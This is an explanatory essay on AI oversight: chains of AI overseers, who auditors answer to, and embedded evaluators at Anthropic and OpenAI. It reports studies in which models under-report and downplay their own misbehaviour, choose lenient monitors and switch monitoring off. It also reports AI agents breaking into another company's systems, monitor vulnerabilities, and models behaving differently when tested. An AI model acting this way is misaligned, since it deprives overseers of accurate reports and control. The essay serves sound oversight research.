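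Suppose the system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and each extra point of general rating adds one point to both checking and evading. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model. A single overseer is then still 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each overseer has an even chance, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. Four steps raise this to 33%, but eight lower it to 27%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage between equals, a single step works better than a chain.

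Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

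Debate looks much safer than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, the chain improves on guessing by less than two percentage points. The estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems, and a developer would have to repeat the process. Even a chain that failed only 1% of the time would probably fail at least once in 69 uses.

The games are a rough guide to real oversight. Engels and colleagues told models to misbehave, and a system that training had made deceptive might behave differently. The planted faults only had to get past automated tests and an AI overseer, and a person would often have found them obvious. More capable models did better at planting faults mainly because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. In Wargames, a third AI model decided what happened, and describing an escape is much easier than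 carrying one out. The overseer also won whenever the AI failed to escape, so the score included no penalty for obstructing useful work.

Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results for the chains without running them. They assumed that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once a weaker one has beaten it. In practice, stopping one attempt to plant a fault in the refund code wouldn't show that the model responsible was fit to check the next model.

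## To whom should the overseer answer, and how independent are AI auditors today?

Someone at the end of any chain of overseers has to decide what to do about their verdicts. In the shop, that might be a manager who has promised customers the new refund system by Friday. If the manager can replace any reviewer who rejects the code, the reviewer's skill may not matter much.

An overseer answers to whoever has the power to:

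- select it;
- pay it;
- dismiss it;
- control what it sees;
- decide what it may publish.

Different people can hold these powers, and someone who holds only one can often make the others ineffective. The shop's owner might choose, pay and protect the reviewer, but the reviewer still won't find the double payment if the manager withholds the file that contains the fault.

This can go wrong even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each one approves 90% of sound code changes and 20% of faulty ones, and their errors are independent. A manager who can consult five reviewers and show the owner a single favourable report will get such a report for about 67% of faulty changes (1 − 0.8⁵) and for almost every sound one. An approval from a single reviewer multiplies the odds that the code is sound by 4.5, but an approval selected this way multiplies them by only about 1.5. Persuasion weakened approvals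 in the same way in an earlier example, but here the cause is the manager's choice of which report to show. The owner can prevent this by insisting on seeing every report the manager commissions.

### Who controls an AI overseer?

An AI overseer can't be pressured through its pay, but someone still writes its instructions, trains it, decides what it reads and keeps its logs. Changing its instructions from blocking anything doubtful to blocking only clear violations has the same effect as replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, but attracts less attention because nobody has to leave. Anthropic trains and instructs the classifier that checks its own agent in auto mode, so the classifier is separate from the agent but not from the company.

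A worse arrangement gives the overseen system some of this control. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested what four models do when they can choose whether to report their own misbehaviour, and to whom. The 150 tasks were designed to tempt the models. Some were maths and science problems with a hint about the answer, and in half of these the hint looked like leaked material. Others asked for personal advice and included facts such as the user's age, to see whether the model would tailor its advice to those facts.

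The models could use one tool to report themselves to an AI or human monitor, and another to switch a monitor off. GPT-5 then read each full session and decided whether the model had misbehaved, and how seriously. When reporting was optional, the number of reports was only about 16% of the number of cases that warranted one. This figure rose to about 87% when the instructions required models to use at least one tool. It reached 147% when the instructions tied the model's evaluation to using a tool, because models also reported sessions in which GPT-5 had found nothing wrong.

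Golchin and Wetter claim in their abstract that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but the results in their appendix are less extreme. The models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity. They described 474 of these as low severity, and never described any case as high. An overseer would therefore have learned almost nothing from the models' own ratings about which cases to read first.

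Most models chose the AI monitor more often than the human one. Their stated reasons were that it was more efficient or less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither. When Golchin and Wetter offered an AI monitor and three human ones (junior, senior and lead), models mostly chose the AI or the junior human, rarely the senior human and almost never the lead.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. A more innocent explanation is that the models sent minor matters to junior staff, as an office would, since they had called nearly all of these matters minor. The monitors never gave verdicts, so the models could judge them only by job title. On either explanation, a system that rates its own misconduct also influences who hears about it.

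Two of the models often switched monitoring off. In a version where the first two attempts to use a tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs with two monitors, and gpt-oss-120b in 20–24% of runs. Switching a monitor off also counted as using a tool, so the models may not have been resisting oversight. Even so, these results are a good reason not to let a system switch off its own monitors.

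### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest experimental evidence on whom auditors should answer to comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Many industrial plants there must submit a yearly audit, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative.

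The researchers picked about half the plants at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

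The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been polluting most. This is the most important result for AI oversight because it shows that changing who an auditor answers to can change how the audited company behaves, as well as the contents of the report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Auditors of AI systems might also respond less to such changes, because their findings are harder to check. A second person can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would sabotage its developer.

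A simple calculation shows why this difference matters. Let G be what an auditor gains from a false clean report, L what they lose if someone exposes it, f the share of reports that someone re-checks, and d the chance that a re-check exposes a false one. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if:

f × d × L > G

Suppose a false report earns an auditor £10,000 in repeat business and exposure costs it £100,000. If the regulator re-checks one report in five and a re-check exposes 80% of false ones, lying costs the auditor £16,000 on average, which is more than it earns. If unreliable tests mean a re-check exposes only 30%, the average cost falls to £6,000 and lying becomes profitable. Poor tests therefore weaken an auditor's incentive to be honest as well as its ability to find problems.

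Financial auditing has had a similar failure. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon followed. In 2002, the US Congress put independent board members in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor, restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the company, and created a body to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits. We can't tell from one scandal whether the fees caused Andersen's failure, but the Gujarat experiment makes that explanation more plausible.

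### Auditors inside AI companies

Early outside testing of AI models was informal. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has tested models for several developers, describes its first arrangements in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing power, and METR wrote that the field needed formal agreements that commit companies to providing access.

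Pressure for such agreements grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

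Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

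In September, Anthropic promised to bring independent auditors inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Companies usually call such auditors embedded evaluators or assessors.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

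Reuters reports that METR is so far the only auditor in the highest of three tiers. Auditors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. Auditors in the highest tier also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider moving it up after its current review.

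METR published its own proposed conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that auditors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

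- Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

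The terms differ a good deal between these agreements:

| Developer and auditor | Access | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic's criteria exclude financial dependence | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
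| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with agreed claims, models and periods | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Unclear | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | None, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |
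| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal models and systems, for studying training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Both companies chose their own auditors, whereas auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random. Even excellent auditors may feel pressure because a developer can decline to renew a pilot. Transluce has refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models still needs companies to give it access.

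OpenAI's terms also give it more control over individual auditors and what they learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member and will decide on any request for further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

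Critics argue that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to interview employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Those messages would show what staff tell each other when no auditor is asking. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that auditors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

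Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the promise but has voluntarily let credible partners carry out useful investigations. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like a contract for OpenAI. That seems right, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be the researchers whose training runs it is helping to debug. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it isn't an independent audit.

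### Why companies redact, and what redaction hides

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what auditors find. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A report that explains exactly how an agent got past a monitor could help others do the same before the company repairs the monitor. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI therefore asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

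The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a detail of how OpenAI rewards its models might be valuable to competitors and also explain why the models learned to hide mistakes. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Reuters had reported earlier in October that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted significant control over what auditors could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

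One compromise lets auditors disclose that there is information they can't share. Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers can then treat a refusal as evidence of a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with nothing to hide declines one request in ten, and a developer with a serious problem declines four in ten. If refusals are independent, each one would multiply the odds of a serious problem by four.

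A company can make its refusals less informative by refusing many harmless requests too. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but readers can't easily check why OpenAI refused a particular request.

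The restriction on internal-only models is more serious, because Transluce can examine at least one of them but can publish results only about released models. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public won't learn what Transluce finds about those risks. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. That takes some control away from OpenAI's executives, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

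### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company depends on employees who know where the problems are. The company can fire those employees, even though it can't remove them from the audit team.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property.

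Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. The three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter mentioned and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

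The public evidence isn't enough to settle this dispute. OpenAI hasn't described the violations, and the former employees are recounting conversations that others at the company may remember differently. METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a real rule and still lose their job mainly for other reasons.

The dismissals could discourage candour even if they were justified. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to say little. Written rules about what staff may tell auditors would help, as would a promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake in an authorised interview. OpenAI says it is very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, but its new agreements give staff little freedom to talk. For example, if an employee who isn't on Apollo Research's approved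 list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

### What the law requires

Companies signed these agreements voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditors without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

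California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Legislators have considered outside auditing in Illinois's SB 315 and two other California bills. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require a state agency to enrol AI auditors and accept complaints about their conduct. Such a register could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but a developer could still choose its favourite from the list.

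SB 813, also introduced in California in 2025, proposed private organisations that would certify AI systems under the supervision of the state's attorney general. Developers of certified systems would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would give them a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Certifiers would compete for their business, much as Gujarat's auditors did. The attorney general would therefore have to re-check certifiers' work and remove bad certifiers.

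Two federal bills would give the government different roles in AI auditing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers couldn't choose or dismiss that overseer, but the government could, and a future administration might want favourable results. The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would instead have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, which would improve the quality of audits more than their independence.

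Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would rather withhold. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says were 80 incidents of lost control, including the Hugging Face attack. A judge OpenAI didn't choose can order it to hand over documents. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm, whereas an auditor inside the company might find a problem in time to stop a training run.

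### Getting past the developer's account

An auditor who reads a developer's safety report is like a judge reading one side's argument. The developer knows much more about its systems than the auditor does, writes fluently about them and wants a good result. To resist persuasion, the auditor needs evidence that the developer didn't produce for the audit.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard independent evidence can be to get. For its review of a 2025 report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents are probably the most useful for checking Anthropic's claims, because the people who wrote them may not have expected an outsider to read them, but Anthropic still chose which ones to share. In a later review of a section on automated AI research, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially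 on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

A developer has less room to choose a flattering summary when auditors see the raw records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working towards an answer. These notes can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out, but they can also omit what influenced the model's decision. An auditor should therefore compare them with records of what the model did, just as the shop compares the refund code's report with the bank's records.

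Private interviews serve a similar purpose. An employee may be more candid when no manager is listening, and may know about a failed test that appears in no document the auditor has seen. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that the interviews were meant to gather without going through the company.

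Repeating a test bypasses the company more completely, because nobody's explanation affects the result. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Reading Anthropic's description of the monitors would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities. Finding none in three weeks would have proved much less, as with the attacks on early operating systems.

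Auditors who stay for months can do more of this, but they also face slower forms of persuasion, because they eat lunch with the people they assess and may come to share their assumptions. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Those inspectors have legal powers and government salaries, which METR lacks, and some still deferred to the banks before the 2008 financial crisis, according to a review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Rotating staff, or having a second team review the evidence without meeting the developer, might help.

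### What six people can check

METR has six people inside Anthropic and Apollo Research will have six inside OpenAI, but the systems they study produce far more text than they could read. Suppose that one session in a thousand contains serious misconduct. If three people each read six sessions an hour, eight hours a day, for six days, they will read 864 sessions. If they choose the sessions at random and always recognise misconduct when they see it, they have about a 58% chance of finding at least one case. They would need to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance.

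This calculation works only if the auditors draw the sample. If the developer picks the sessions, reading 3,000 of them shows only that the developer could find 3,000 without obvious problems. Apollo Research and METR will work within limits that OpenAI has agreed to, so their conclusions will apply to the models, periods and training runs that those limits cover, and may not apply to the rest of the company.

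The science of testing is also weak. Research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they detect a test, so a model that behaves well in testing may not do so in use. Bad results are easier to interpret, but auditors have no agreed way to turn either good or bad results into a probability that a model will cause serious harm. Two competent teams could disagree about the same evidence, which makes it harder to tell a lenient auditor from one who honestly reached a different view.

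Auditors have started to rely on AI systems to read more than people can. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, though they described the agents' judgment and reliability as much worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Such agents also have the problems of AI judges, including the risk that bad arguments in the transcripts will persuade them. If the agents come from the company under audit, they may share blind spots with the models they are examining.

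Human auditors could adapt Gujarat's re-checks by rereading a random sample of the sessions that their AI agents had cleared. If they reread 300 and found no serious misconduct, they could be 95% confident that the agents had missed it in fewer than about 1% of cleared sessions. In a million cleared sessions, the agents could still have missed serious misconduct in almost 10,000.
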